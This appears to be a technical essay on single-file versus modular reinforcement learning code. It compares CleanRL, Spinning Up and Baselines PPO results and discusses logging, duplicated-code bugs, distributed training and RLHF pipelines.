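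OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a 2018 course with accompanying code, is closer to CleanRL than to Baselines. Its algorithms share almost no code, and each has just two files, one for the algorithm and one for its utilities. OpenAI wanted the code to resemble the pseudocode in papers, so it left out many tricks, including observation normalization. Spinning Up's PPO stops updating the policy on a batch once the KL divergence passes a threshold, which the Baselines code doesn't do.

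OpenAI warns that Spinning Up's code does not necessarily match the best published results and that researchers should be careful about using it for benchmark comparisons. Its PPO omits observation normalization, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found crucial on four of five robot tasks. A new method that beats Spinning Up's PPO may do so because it normalizes observations.

### Two meanings of "modular"

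After comparing PPO and TRPO, Engstrom and colleagues called for modular design of deep reinforcement learning methods, so that researchers can tell how each component affects training. The ICLR Blog Track post argues against scattering the code over many files, but a single file can still let researchers test each component separately if each step has its own switch. The post's `ppo.py`, for example, includes Spinning Up's early stopping but leaves it off unless the user sets `--target-kl`.

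The two recommendations conflict when researchers compare algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues needed PPO and TRPO to use the same reward scaling. If both algorithms import it from one module, they match automatically. With single files, each algorithm has its own copy, and a researcher who corrects only one makes the comparison unfair. Single files are therefore better suited to studying one algorithm and its variants than to comparing different algorithms.

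### Agreement with Baselines

The most direct way to test a rewritten program is to check whether it reproduces the original's scores. The table compares CleanRL's PPO with the last version of Baselines. The Atari scores and CleanRL's robot scores come from CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* documentation, and the Baselines robot scores come from the ICLR Blog Track post. Each program ran three times per task.

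| Task | CleanRL | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 415 ± 28 | 407 ± 32 |
| Pong | 20.4 ± 0.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| BeamRider | 1,916 ± 485 | 2,643 ± 670 |
| Breakout, recurrent network | 129 ± 31 | 139 ± 51 |
| Hopper | 2,383 ± 272 | 2,449 ± 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,288 ± 572 | 3,142 ± 982 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,443 ± 46 | 2,149 ± 1,166 |

The scores are close on Breakout, Pong and Hopper, but CleanRL scored 27 to 33 percent lower on BeamRider, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. If the ± figures are standard deviations, none of these gaps is much larger than 1.5 standard errors, so three runs are too few to tell whether CleanRL really performs worse. The robot runs also used different versions of the tasks, though CleanRL's developers say this makes little difference. Hundal and colleagues provide stronger evidence of agreement on Atari. In their tests on 56 games, CleanRL and Baselines performed about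 equally well overall.

A faithful copy reproduces the original's failures too. On MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, both programs scored −200 in every run, which means the car never reached the top.

### Public logs and reuse

Source code alone is often not enough to repeat an experiment, because the packages it depends on keep changing. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) contains records of nearly 25,000 training runs, totaling about 72,000 hours. Each record includes the settings, the package versions, and the exact command with its random seed. For a CleanRL run, a small tool prints the commands to install the recorded packages, download the single source file, and start the same run again.

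Modular libraries can also benefit from records of the code and commands behind each run. In one case study, Huang and colleagues retrieved these for Stable-Baselines3's PPO runs and changed only the critic's training target. The critic learned from the actual returns (equivalent to λ = 1) instead of the usual blend of rewards and predictions. Over 15 tasks with three new runs each, this hurt performance on Atari but made little difference on simulated robots and other simple physics tasks. Yuan and colleagues later made the same change for language models as part of a set of changes that prevented collapse on long answers, so the best target depends on the problem.

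Other developers have adopted the single-file format. *Clean Offline RL* (CORL) uses it for algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, and PureJaxRL uses it for fast training with the JAX library. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names CORL as the inspiration for its code and praises the public logs of both CORL and CleanRL. PettingZoo's *CleanRL* tutorial on training several agents in one game is a complete training script mirrored from CleanRL's examples.

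This reuse is good evidence that researchers find single files convenient, but not that single-file code produces more reliable results. Some users also outgrow the format. Rejax, a popular offshoot of PureJaxRL, splits the code across several files and adds more algorithms and logging options.

### Fixes that must reach every copy

CleanRL deliberately duplicates code to keep each file readable, and it is not meant to be imported as a library. Its documentation lists ten versions of PPO, so an error in the GAE calculation could need correcting in all ten, as well as in any copies outside the project.

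When an episode ends, EnvPool, a fast simulator package, returns the last state of that episode, while the standard interface returns the first state of the next one. CleanRL's PPO code is written for the standard interface, so it stores the wrong state at that point. CleanRL warns of this bug in more than one EnvPool version of PPO and adds that performance does not seem to suffer. But the basic EnvPool version scored only 211 ± 152 on Breakout, compared with 415 ± 28 for the ordinary `ppo_atari.py`. The bug may not be the cause, because the EnvPool version did better than the ordinary one on BeamRider and ran on newer versions of the games.

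Shared code would let a developer fix an error once for every algorithm, but a new mistake would also spread to every algorithm, and researchers who had never opened the shared file might not notice it. Raffin and colleagues regard code duplication as the main weakness of self-contained implementations like Spinning Up's, which has had no major update since 2020.

### Training on many machines

A single-file implementation can train on several GPUs, as CleanRL's multi-GPU version of its Atari code does. Using a single file gets harder when data collection and learning run at the same time on different machines, because the age of the data then depends on how fast each part runs.

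The *Open RL Benchmark* paper reports that moolib, a distributed library, produced markedly different learning curves on different hardware with identical hyperparameters. Reading moolib's code and a run's settings is therefore not enough to predict how well the run will train. Cleanba, a newer distributed platform with its own versions of PPO and IMPALA, gave consistent curves across hardware.

For video games, the ICLR Blog Track post recommends making the simulators faster to avoid the problem. Switching to EnvPool made PPO three times as fast, and after some tuning the program solved Pong in five minutes on one desktop-class GPU. This approach rarely works for language models, because the policy itself is too large.

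### From one file to an RLHF pipeline

OpenAI's code for summarizing Reddit posts, like Baselines, spread its implementation details across several files. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* links to two files for shortening prompts, a third for setting the reward head's initial weights, and a fourth for extracting the final score. Shengyi Huang and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline from scratch and released the code, the trained models and the training metrics, including those from failed runs. Huang worked at Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, and so could easily apply the lessons of the reproduction to TRL's PPO trainer.

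Even code written for readability has to leave much of the work to libraries when the models are this large. Training with AdamW in mixed precision typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records. The Hopper policy and critic, with about 10,000 weights, need 160 kilobytes. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy needs about 110 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a single H100 GPU, before counting the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Huang and colleagues used eight H100s and a library called DeepSpeed to divide the training state among them. For the largest model, they also moved the reward and reference models to the computer's main memory. Two other libraries supplied the Pythia model code and launched the parallel processes.

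GRPO fits into one file more easily than PPO because it needs no code for a critic. With a small model and a math checker, the whole training loop can be a short program. Such a program is good for learning the algorithm, but it leaves out some of what affects a large run in a framework such as verl, OpenRLHF or NeMo-RL, where separate programs generate the answers, check them and update the model.

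| Question about a training run | Can a single training file answer it? |
|---|---|
| How does the code turn scores into advantages? | Yes |
| How much weight does each token of a long answer get? | Yes |
| Where does Adam add its epsilon? | No, the optimizer library decides |
| Do generation and training assign the same probability to a token? | No, it depends on both programs and their numerical precision |
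| Which version of the policy wrote each part of an answer? | Only if generation and training take turns |
| What score does an answer get if its check times out? | Only if the file contains the checker |

A single file leaves important questions unanswered. Huang and colleagues traced larger early policy updates to epsilon's position, and Pan found training failures that developers blamed on mismatched probabilities. A short reference file is still useful at this scale because it can provide the expected advantages and losses when researchers test a framework on recorded answers.
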